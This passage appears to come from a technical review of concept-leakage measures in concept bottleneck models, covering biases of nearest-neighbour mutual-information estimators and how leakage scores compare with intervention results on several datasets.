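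Kraskov and colleagues use the distance ε from the joint plot for the separate counts too. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains that they do this because the errors probably wouldn't cancel if one estimated the entropies H(x), H(y) and H(x, y) separately and combined them.

The choice of k also determines the resolution. A small k captures finer structure, but a large k gives a steadier estimate. *Evaluation of mutual information estimators on nonlinear dynamic systems* (2008) compares a large k to a small number of bins, but notes that there is no exact conversion because the neighbourhoods shrink where the data are dense.

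That adaptivity would have helped with the hand-built impure representation, whose slots a 20-bin histogram could not resolve. Each slot holds about 94 examples, so the third-nearest neighbour is normally in the same slot, and KSG should recover most of the nearly 5 bits that any two outputs share.

#### A leak that depends on the other output's spread

KSG has its own weakness with small variations. Stretching or squeezing either variable doesn't change the mutual information, but it does change the KSG estimate, because step 2 compares distances in x with distances in y.

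Suppose ĉ₁ is 0.1 or 0.9 depending on c₁, and slightly higher when c₂ is present. The pure output ĉ₂ spreads evenly over 0 to 0.2 or 0.8 to 1. The two outputs share exactly one bit however small the increase is, provided that any noise in ĉ₁ is smaller still. With 1,000 examples and three neighbours, the estimates are about:

| Increase in ĉ₁ when c₂ is present | Estimated shared information |
|---|---|
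| 0.1 | 1 bit |
| 0.001 | 0.46 bits |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 bits |

The third neighbour is typically about 0.001 away because ĉ₂ is spread out. Any structure in ĉ₁ finer than that falls inside the neighbourhood and doesn't affect the counts.

The threshold below which KSG misses a difference depends on how widely the *other* output varies and on the size of the test set. It has nothing to do with the label predictor, though missing a difference of 0.0002 might not matter, because a label predictor could hardly use it. Rescaling both outputs to the same variance, as scikit-learn does, would not remove this problem, but replacing each value by its rank before running KSG would, because ranks spread the values of ĉ₁ out evenly.

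The same sensitivity affects comparisons between soft and logit models. The sigmoid function is reversible, so a probability and its logit contain the same information, yet KSG can return different values for the two.

### Labels and repeated values

KSG assumes that both variables are continuous. In CTL one of them is the label, which isn't. For this case scikit-learn uses an estimator that Ross published in 2014. For each example, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest output among examples *with the same label*, and then counts how many examples of any label lie closer than that. The estimate is

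I = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(N_y) + ψ(m)],

where N_y is the number of examples with the same label and m is the count, including the example itself. If the output separates the labels completely, m equals k and the estimate is close to H(y). If the output is unrelated to a label with two equally common values, the count is about twice as large and the estimate is close to zero.

Scikit-learn lowers k for rare labels. If a species has only three photographs, each has only two possible neighbours of the same species, so k becomes two for that species. Scikit-learn drops labels that occur only once.

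Repeated output values are a more serious problem. If KSG is run directly on two identical copies of 1,000 fair coin flips, recorded as 0 and 1, each example's third-nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so ε carries no information. Both counts are about 499, and the formula gives −6.6 bits when the true value is 1. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a paper on astronomical measurements, warns of the same effect in the underlying entropy estimates, where duplicates produce minus infinity.

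The usual remedy is to add noise so small that it only breaks ties. In scikit-learn, the noise is about 10⁻¹⁰ after rescaling. This works well for the two coins because the noise is independent within each group of equal values, so the estimate returns to about 1 bit.

Soft CBMs, like hard ones, can produce repeated values. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a computer stores the probability for any logit above about 17 as exactly 1, so a confident soft CBM can have a block of identical outputs alongside continuous ones. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops a nearest-neighbour method for such mixtures. Because the method estimates conditional mutual information, it could in principle also estimate I(y; ĉ | c), although not with 112 concepts at once, because the dimension is too high.

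### Strong dependence and the size of the sample

The 8.6 bits for a perfect copy is an artefact. Two identical continuous variables have infinite mutual information, and 8.6 bits is just the highest value that the formula can give for 1,000 examples and k = 3. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, derived this kind of ceiling. For the second KSG version and two variables, they prove that an estimate can only come within δ nats of the true value I if

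N ≥ e^(−(k−1)/k) × e^(I − δ) + 1.

Each additional bit therefore doubles the number of examples required. With three neighbours and δ = 0.1, estimating a true value of 15 bits takes at least about 15,000 examples, and 20 bits about 490,000. Their simulations required even more examples, but the number grew at the same exponential rate.

KSG treats the points inside each neighbourhood as evenly spread. This is wrong when y almost equals x, because the points then lie along a thin diagonal line and most of the square around them is empty. Gao and colleagues correct for this by fitting a rotated rectangle to the neighbours and using its smaller area. In tests with 5,000 examples, the corrected estimate kept rising as they reduced the noise, while the KSG estimate levelled off. A follow-up, *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015), replaces the assumption of even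 spread with a locally fitted bell curve.

An example in scikit-learn's documentation shows how sample size limits the estimate. It has 50 data points, almost no noise, and three features, only one of which affects the target. The estimate for that feature is 2.645 nats, just below the maximum of 2.98 for 50 data points, but the true value is above 9 nats if the feature's coefficient is at least 1. The estimates for the two irrelevant features are 0.117 and 0.029 nats, although their true values are zero.

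The ceiling is unlikely to affect CTL much, because an output can carry at most H(y) bits of information about the label, which is 7.64 bits for the birds. It is more likely to affect ICL, because the information two outputs share has no such limit. If two logits are both nearly exact functions of the same unannotated feature, such as the brightness of the photograph, their estimated mutual information will mostly reflect the size of the test set. The worst pairs all get estimates near the ceiling, where KSG can no longer rank them.

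A better estimator can raise the ceiling on reported mutual information, but only by assuming something about the data. Suppose a method reports a lower bound on mutual information that is guaranteed to be correct 95% of the time for every possible distribution. If it receives 1,000 examples in which y equals x and no value repeats, the variable could be continuous, with infinite mutual information, or it could take one of a million equally likely values, with 19.9 bits. A sample from the second kind of variable has no repeats 61% of the time, and then it looks exactly like a sample from the first. The method therefore can't report more than 20 bits in over about 8% of samples from the continuous variable without violating its guarantee for some variable of the second kind. McAllester and Stratos published a general version of this limit in 2020, in which the highest certifiable value grows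 only with the logarithm of the sample size.

This limit matters little for a leak of one or two bits, but it rules out using certified bounds to show that a bottleneck passes on nearly all the information in the photograph.

### Vectors and single numbers

In embedding models, the estimator has to find neighbours among vectors, which gets harder as the vectors have more dimensions. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* cites a result that KSG's bias shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the two variables' combined number of dimensions. Halving the bias therefore takes four times as many examples for two single numbers, and 2³² (about four billion) times as many for two embeddings of 16 numbers each.

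The estimator's variance falls in proportion to 1/N regardless of dimension, so repeated runs on large samples can agree closely and still be far from the true value.

This is a good reason not to subtract a true concept's information from its embedding's, even though doing so would supply the baseline missing from the embedding versions of CTL and ICL. Suppose a concept is present half the time and the label equals the concept. Its embedding has 16 numbers. The first is between 0 and 1 and is above 0.5 exactly when the concept is present, and the other 15 are random. The embedding and the true concept each contain exactly one bit of information about the label.

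With 1,000 examples and k = 3, Ross's method gives almost 1 bit for the first number alone. For the whole embedding, the third-nearest example with the same label is typically almost 0.5 away in at least one coordinate, because the random numbers rarely all match. A neighbourhood that wide includes many examples with the other label, so the estimate drops to roughly half a bit. The difference between embedding and true concept is then about −0.5 when it should be 0, so a real leak of similar size could go undetected.

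The same caution applies to comparing embedding models that use vectors of different lengths. If one model uses 8 numbers per concept and another uses 32, the second may score lower only because its vectors are further from their neighbours.

A clearly positive estimate is still evidence that two variables are related. When Kraskov and colleagues tested the estimator on independent variables, the estimate was zero, apart from random error, in every dimension they tried. The bias in this example likewise makes a real relation look weaker and does not create a false one.

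### Dividing by an entropy

ICL divides the shared information by √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)), which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 if the outputs are discrete. Entropy behaves differently for continuous variables. Its usual extension is *differential entropy*,

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx,

where p is the probability density. For a variable that spreads evenly over a total width w, this is log₂ w. It is 0 for a width of 1 and −3.3 bits for a width of 0.1. A variable that stays between 0 and 1 can never have a positive differential entropy, so every output of a soft CBM has a value of zero or less.

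Differential entropy also depends on the units. Multiplying a variable by 10 adds log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits to its entropy but leaves its mutual information with other variables unchanged. The impure ĉ₁ from the binning example and a pure ĉ₂ with the same spread share one bit, and each covers a total width of 0.4. Multiplying both outputs by the same factor gives:

| Factor | Entropy of each output | Shared information divided by √(h₁h₂) |
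|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.32 bits | 0.76 |
| 2 | −0.32 bits | 3.11 |
| 2.5 | 0 | undefined |
| 5 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10 | 2 bits | 0.50 |
| 100 | 5.32 bits | 0.19 |

The leak is the same in all six rows. Multiplying only the second output by 5 leaves one entropy negative and the other positive, so the formula takes the square root of a negative number.

Even with fixed units, the fraction can change when the leak does not. Suppose a soft CBM becomes more confident during training, so that each output covers a total width of only 0.04 instead of 0.4, but the copy of c₂ remains intact. The entropy falls from −1.32 to −4.64 bits and the fraction from 0.76 to 0.22, so ICL would wrongly show a large improvement. For 0/1 outputs with tie-breaking noise of 10⁻¹⁰, the entropy is about −30 bits, and two identical outputs would score 0.03, whereas the discrete formula gives 1.

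Software written for nearest-neighbour estimation makes this easy to do by accident. For example, the entropy function in the package infovar estimates differential entropy with three neighbours by default, so it seems natural to use it with KSG.

Binning the outputs before computing their entropy avoids negative values, but the result then depends on the number of bins, as it otherwise depends on the units. The outputs in the table have an entropy of 2 bits with 10 bins and 5.32 bits with 100 bins, the same values as for factors of 10 and 100. An ICL value therefore has a definite meaning only when the entropy estimator, any bins, and the form of the outputs are specified. Parisini and colleagues have published their code, so others can at least repeat their convention exactly.

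The version of ICL with a common denominator has the same problem. CTL doesn't when the label is a class, because H(y) is then an ordinary entropy, but it would if the label were continuous.

A simpler solution is to report the excess shared information in bits, without dividing it. If a scale is needed, one can divide by the entropies of the two *true* concepts. These concepts are discrete, and their entropies are the same for every model on a data set. For encoding A, this gives 1, since ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ share one bit and each true concept has one bit of entropy. The result can exceed 1 when two outputs share more information than their true concepts could, but that seems informative.

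### Cutting at zero

Random error remains even when an estimator has no bias. *MIC* (2008), which uses the KSG method for clustering, reports that the estimates seem to be strictly unbiased when the true mutual information is zero. If so, some estimates must be negative to balance the positive ones. But scikit-learn replaces every negative estimate with 0 because true mutual information can't be negative. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but it biases an average of many estimates upward.

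The cut that CTL and ICL make after subtracting the baseline has the same effect. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around a true difference μ, the average after the cut is

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below the given one. For σ = 0.02, this gives:

| True difference | Average after the cut |
|---|---|
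| −0.02 | 0.002 |
| −0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.02 | 0.022 |
| 0.04 | 0.040 |

Differences well above the noise are nearly unaffected, but a model with no leakage gets a false score of 0.4σ. Averaging over more concepts reduces the standard error without reducing the false score. With 112 concepts and independent errors, the average would be 0.008 with a standard error of 0.001, which looks like very strong evidence of leakage.

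False leakage also depends on the size of the test set. The variance falls as 1/N, so using a quarter of the data doubles both the standard deviation and the false leakage. Two groups scoring the same clean model could therefore get 0.008 and 0.016 if one used a quarter as much test data as the other.

Published values for well-behaved models are often in this range. In the bird experiments with f-CBM, for example, all the models have ICL values between 0.006 and 0.012. Without knowing σ for those experiments, we can't tell whether these values are higher than a clean model would get.

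Averaging the signed differences before the cut removes the bias, but leaks in some concepts can then cancel losses in others. Another option is to keep the cut and estimate the false part of the score separately. Shuffling the outputs among photographs with the same true concept value removes any extra label information but preserves the label information each output carries through its own concept. Running the full calculation on the shuffled outputs, including the cut, then gives the CTL a clean model would get on that test set.

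## Whether the scores agree with one another and with interventions

The scores often disagree about which representation leaks. Better estimates would not remove all of the disagreement, because the scores measure different kinds of surplus information. When Parisini and colleagues compared scores on trained CBMs, CTL best predicted which models fail after a person corrects their concepts. This supports CTL, but a model can also pass or fail that test for reasons unrelated to leakage.

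### Five scores on the four encodings

These values come from the earlier sections and assume ideal probes and exact probabilities. A clean representation of independent concepts gets 0.50 on NIS and 0 on the other scores.

| Encoding | OIS | NIS | Conditional measure | Average CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
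| D | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No score detects the surplus in all four encodings. Only the conditional measure detects it in C, and only NIS detects it in D. OIS, NIS and ICL rank A as worse than B, while CTL and the conditional measure rank B as worse.

Eight of the twelve clean values follow from what the scores are meant to measure. OIS, NIS and ICL are 0 or 0.50 for B and C because the hidden bits contain no information about any annotated concept. The conditional measure is 0 for A and D because the true concepts already determine the label. The OIS of 0 for B is acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether "black wings" also reveals "black tail".

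The other four clean values are harder to defend. In D, the outputs contain a hidden copy of an annotated concept. OIS and ICL should detect this, but they are computed from only one or two outputs at a time. CTL misses the label information in C and D for the same reason.

### The intervention score

To find out which score is most useful in practice, Parisini and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of interventions. Their *intervention score* is

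(label accuracy of a predictor trained on the true concepts) − (label accuracy of the model's own predictor when it receives the true concepts).

A score of 0 means that the model's label predictor works as well on the true concepts as a predictor trained on them. The score uses a trained predictor as the reference, rather than 100% accuracy, so that a model isn't penalised if its label predictor is too simple for the task. Computing the score replaces all concepts at once, so the order of corrections doesn't matter.

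One experiment illustrates the idea with the label of encoding A, c₁ OR c₂. It compared a hard CBM with two soft ones, trained with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01. In the model with the lower λ, the output for c₁ followed the label more closely than it followed c₁. When the concepts were then corrected in random order, the hard model's label accuracy rose with each correction, and the models that leaked more did worse.

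The intervention score depends on the label predictor, while OIS, NIS, CTL and ICL depend only on the concept outputs. The two linear predictors from the earlier section receive identical outputs but use different ones. With the true concepts as input, the first is always right and has an intervention score of 0. The second always outputs label 0, is right half the time, and has a score of 0.5. So even a perfect measure of the information in the outputs would not match the intervention score exactly.

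### Model pairs with the same accuracy

For three of their datasets, Parisini and colleagues picked two models with almost the same accuracy but different responses to interventions:

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
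| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The model in the last row gets every concept and every label right, so a correction only replaces numbers such as 0.93 with 1. Yet after all the corrections, its label accuracy falls to about 33%.

In all three pairs, the model with the worse intervention score was leakier according to both CTL and ICL. OIS varied too much from run to run to separate the models clearly. NIS tended to be lower for the model that leaked more. Parisini and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible reason is that a more obvious leak can get a lower NIS, as described earlier.

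The comparison covers only six models, which the researchers chose because their intervention scores differed. The error margins come from scoring each model five times without retraining it. OIS trains new probes each time, while CTL's nearest-neighbour estimate hardly changes when repeated on the same outputs. CTL's narrow margins therefore show that it is repeatable, but they do not measure its bias, which would be the same in every run.

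### Correlations on eight datasets

The larger test covers soft and logit CBMs with between six and nine values of λ, each trained five times. For TabularToy and dSprites, this gives 60 models per dataset. The researchers used a version of each artificial dataset with weakly related or independent concepts and another with strongly related ones. They added the birds and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts and a label of benign or malignant. These are the correlations between each score and the intervention score:

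| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, independent | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

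CTL has a higher correlation than OIS on all eight datasets, but ICL has a lower one than OIS on three (both dSprites versions and the 3dshapes version with related concepts). The differences on those three are only 0.01 to 0.07, but they contradict Parisini and colleagues' conclusion that CTL and ICL "systematically outperform OIS across all datasets". The correlation is significant at the 5% level on all eight datasets for CTL, five for ICL and three for OIS.

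The individual gaps between CTL and OIS are less certain than they look. CTL's correlation of 0.75 on the first TabularToy set has a p-value of 0.0034, which is about what we would expect from 13 independent models rather than 60. With 13 models, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.9, which includes the 0.49 for OIS. CTL's lead on all eight datasets is better evidence than any single gap. If the two scores were equally good, one or the other would lead on all eight about once in 128 times, or somewhat more often because several of the datasets are variants of one another.

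Some of OIS's disadvantage may come from noise in its probes. If this noise caused half of the variance in OIS between models, a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.49, and averaging five runs per model would raise the observed value to about 0.64. The noise is still a practical drawback, but averaging can reduce it. Averaging wouldn't help, however, if OIS measured the wrong thing.

The comparison also lacks a simple baseline. A higher λ usually lowers both the leakage scores and the intervention score, so almost any quantity that falls with λ would correlate with the intervention score. Concept error might correlate quite well. The paper doesn't report correlations for concept accuracy or for λ itself, so it is unclear how much CTL adds to them. The matched pairs partly address this problem because they keep accuracy nearly constant.

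This test doesn't include the conditional measure I(y; ĉ | c), which couldn't have distinguished the models. With the full concept lists, predictors trained on the true concepts are at least 99.9% accurate, so the measure would be close to zero for every model.

### Hard CBMs as a zero point

Parisini and colleagues also require a leakage score to be zero for hard CBMs, which they define as independently trained models with 0/1 concepts. In their tests, CTL and ICL met this requirement on every dataset. OIS was above zero on all of them, with values similar to those for the leaking models in the matched pairs. NIS was high throughout, even after the researchers rescaled it so that an AUC of 0.5 counts as 0.

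The requirement assumes that hard CBMs can't leak, which is true only if their predictions contain no informative errors. The hard CBM in the earlier example, which is wrong exactly when u = 1, has a CTL of 0.47 when the label is c₁ XOR u, so a score of zero would be incorrect for that model. Independent training doesn't reward such errors, but g may still make more mistakes on some species than on others.

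If the errors are random, CTL will always pass, because random errors can only remove label information from an output and the cut-off sets the resulting negative differences to zero. A CTL of zero for such a model is therefore weak evidence that CTL can detect leakage.

Random errors do raise OIS and NIS. Suppose the concepts are independent, each is present half the time, and each 0/1 prediction is wrong in a random 10% of cases. The AUC of every output for its own concept is then 0.9 instead of 1. With two concepts, OIS is

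(2/2) × √(2 × 0.1²) = 0.14.

For NIS, each output has a correlation of 0.8 with its own concept. When the threshold β is above 0.8, the output falls outside that concept's niche and predicts the concept with an AUC of 0.9. NIS is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, although nothing has leaked.

This is at least consistent with the definition of OIS. More seriously, hard CBMs and leaking CBMs get such similar values that a user can't tell them apart by the score alone.

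### What the intervention score misses

According to Parisini and colleagues, poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage, but good performance doesn't rule it out. The four encodings show how much leakage interventions can miss. In this table, the label predictor relies entirely on the hidden bits in encodings A, C and D, and on all of ĉ₁ in encoding B. It treats an input of 0 as 0.05 and an input of 1 as 0.95.

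| Encoding | Label accuracy before corrections | After all corrections | Predictor trained on true concepts | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0.25 |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| D | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |

In B and C, correcting the concepts reduces the model's accuracy from perfect to chance. Its intervention score is still 0, the best value, because the true concepts contain no information about the label, so the reference predictor can only guess too. The score is least sensitive when the concept list is incomplete, which is also when models tend to leak more.

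In D, the intervention score and CTL disagree in the opposite direction. CTL, OIS and ICL are all 0, but the intervention score detects the hidden copy of c₃ because the label predictor uses it. If the predictor used ĉ₃ instead, the intervention score would also be 0.

#### True values for a logit model

A poor intervention score may not always indicate leakage either, because a label predictor trained on logits needs the true concept values on the same scale. The paper describes an intervention as replacing the predicted value with the true one. If researchers do this literally, a label predictor that learned from logits of −3 and 3 receives 0 and 1 instead.

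On TabularToy, the label is positive when at least two of three concepts are present. A clean logit model can predict it by adding its three outputs and checking whether the sum is above 0. If an intervention replaces those outputs with 0s and 1s, the sum is above 0 whenever any concept is present, so the model is wrong when exactly one is present. In the TabularToy version with a correlation of 0.25 between the hidden variables, that is 31% of cases. The clean model would therefore have an intervention score of 0.31 without any leakage, close to the 0.301 of the logit model in the matched pair.

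This could be a coincidence. The dSprites logit model with λ = 5 has an intervention score of 0, which would be surprising if its inputs had been on the wrong scale. The published code should show whether there was a scaling error. Logit models also tend to have higher CTL, so an error that affected only those models would distort the correlations, making CTL look like a better predictor of intervention scores than it is.

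*Measuring What Matters* avoids the problem in its tests of a CBM with unbounded concept scores. It marks a concept as absent by using the 5th percentile of that concept's scores on the training data, and as present by using the 95th.

#### Embedding models

Parisini and colleagues found embedding models with severe leakage and an intervention score near zero. This is possible because label information can survive in the vector that a correction selects. They therefore reject interventions as a measure of leakage for these models and leave them out of the correlations.

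Alignment leakage can make the response to corrections look better. It occurs when the vector for a concept's true value contains more label information than the vector for its false value. In the extreme case, the vector for the true value encodes the label and the other encodes nothing. Every correction of a wrong concept then gives the label predictor the answer. A user would see accuracy rise with each correction and conclude that the model reasons from the concepts, but accuracy would rise even if the concepts had nothing to do with the label.

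Parisini and colleagues detected alignment leakage on TabularToy and the bird dataset but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K. On the first two, it was stronger in models trained with more interventions.

### Interventions with the model's own answers

*Measuring What Matters* includes a test that separates the effect of correcting a concept from the effect of replacing the model's output for it. The intervention replaces each concept prediction with the same prediction rounded to 0 or 1. This doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so any loss of accuracy must come from information that the rounding removed.

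The test used small images of imaginary robots, which belong to one of two types depending on their body parts. The training images contain only six of the ten foot shapes, and the concept list has one entry for each of these six. The list therefore has no entry for the feet of 40% of the test robots.

The comparison covers an ordinary CBM, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors, and an energy-based CBM. The last two columns give the change in label accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for intervention:

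| Model | CTL | ICL | Own rounded answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The two models with the highest CTL and ICL also lose the most accuracy when they are given their own concept predictions with only the precision changed. The embedding model loses 18 points on this test. An ordinary intervention test would miss this problem, because the model's accuracy improves when it is given the true concept values.

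The energy-based CBM has almost no leakage by either score, but it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label until someone intervenes. On three concept lists that a language model or CLIP wrote, selected or labelled, it lost 40 to 45 points when it switched to its own rounded concepts.

The ordinary CBM's change of exactly zero suggests that its label predictor already works with rounded values. If so, its CTL of 0.052 reflects informative errors, estimation error, or information that never reaches the label predictor. The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

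Rounding also removes some legitimate information. When the probability of "has knees" is 0.55, the label predictor can give this concept little weight, but when it is rounded to 1, the predictor relies on a value that may be wrong. The test uses robots whose label is likely to change with an uncertain concept, so the losses probably overstate the leakage.

The researchers also trained probes on the embedding model's vectors for robots with unseen feet. A probe trained and tested on these robots recognised pointy feet with at least 99% accuracy in all four training runs. Probes trained on familiar robots reached only 30% to 90% accuracy on the unseen ones. The vectors contained the missing concept, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar robots could hardly use. A leakage score whose probe is trained and tested on the same kind of examples would count this information in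 full.

On images of real birds, intervention results contradict LEAK, the score based on growing subsets of concepts. LF-CBM, which learns its concepts from CLIP, had a LEAK of 0.01 on this dataset. *Measuring What Matters* trained the same kind of model on 25 species, and correcting all of its concepts lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. The same intervention raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. The two papers used different attribute labels, and the intervention results come from one run, but a 40-point drop is hard to reconcile with concept outputs that have almost no leakage.

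### Tests of locality and of concept relationships

A concept predictor can also use the wrong part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that determines it, such as the pixels of the tail for "black tail". Their *locality leakage* score is the largest change in a concept's prediction that they can find by altering features outside its region, averaged over concepts. The score is 0 if changes outside the region have no effect, and 1 if they can move every concept prediction from one extreme to the other.

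On artificial images with two objects, locality leakage rose with the number of layers in the concept predictor. OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth and NIS between 0.41 and 0.47, which Raman and colleagues read as no impurity. (An NIS below 0.5 means that the classifier ranked cases slightly worse than guessing, so these values may also reflect a problem with the test data or the probe.)

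OIS and NIS may still be accurate here. Suppose wings and tails have the same colour in every photograph, and a model predicts "black tail" by looking at the wings. Its output equals the true concept on all the data, so it has no impurity, but painting over the wings would change the output. Something similar may happen with the birds, since confident predictions about the tail hardly changed even when the researchers covered a large area around it.

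Encoding A is the reverse case. Its ĉ₁ contains a complete copy of c₂, but changing c₂ moves ĉ₁ by only 0.1, so the effect on locality would look small on ordinary images. Locality leakage measures how far an output moves, while OIS measures what one can infer from the movement.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, test whether a model represents related concepts in similar ways. They assign each concept a vector and list the vectors closest to it. For example, "grey tail" should be near "grey wings". They then measure how much of each list stays the same under four conditions:

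- *Stability* compares two training runs. If on average two of the three nearest concepts are the same in both runs, stability is 0.67.
- *Robustness* compares the original data with slightly altered data.
- *Responsiveness* checks that the lists do change when the data are heavily corrupted.
- *Faithfulness* compares the lists with the effect of each concept on the label.

The researchers report that better values on each of the four measures are associated with lower concept leakage. This indirectly supports the leakage scores, since the two kinds of measure use different calculations. But a badly trained model could do poorly on both without one causing the other. The four measures also can't replace a leakage score, because an output can keep the right neighbours while its exact value encodes something else.

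### The case for keeping some leakage

In a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the evidence that leakage makes a model less interpretable is "often inconclusive". He does not report a new score.

He also argues on practical grounds that a model needs some surplus information to be accurate when the concept list is incomplete, which he considers normal outside benchmarks. Parisini and colleagues report how much incomplete lists limit accuracy. A predictor given the true values of 22 of the 112 bird attributes identifies 83.6% of the birds, compared with 100% for the full list. With 10 of the 18 skin-lesion concepts, accuracy is 84.0%. A model that passes on only the listed concepts can't do better than this, and its errors in predicting those concepts will usually lower its accuracy further.

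The correlations don't refute him, because they come from complete concept lists, where leakage isn't needed for accuracy. They also show whether a label predictor works on true concepts, which is only one part of interpretability. None of the experiments in this section tested whether people found a leaking model harder to understand.

His opponents can reply that good performance under intervention isn't enough, because embedding models with severe leakage also perform well under intervention. Parisini and colleagues cite a result in which such models kept essentially the same accuracy on the bird dataset after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. If the concepts affect accuracy so little, they can hardly explain the predictions.

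Parisini and colleagues also give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the concept list, so the model encodes this information in its output for the grade. A doctor who reads the grade can't see the real reason for the recommendation. If she corrects the grade, she may also change what the model encodes about the spread.

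Espinosa Zarlenga's approach addresses the second problem, since a separate component can preserve the information about the spread when the user corrects the grade. It doesn't solve the first, because the user still can't inspect an unnamed output or tell when it is wrong. For high-risk uses, Parisini and colleagues would rather conclude that the available data don't suit a concept-based model.
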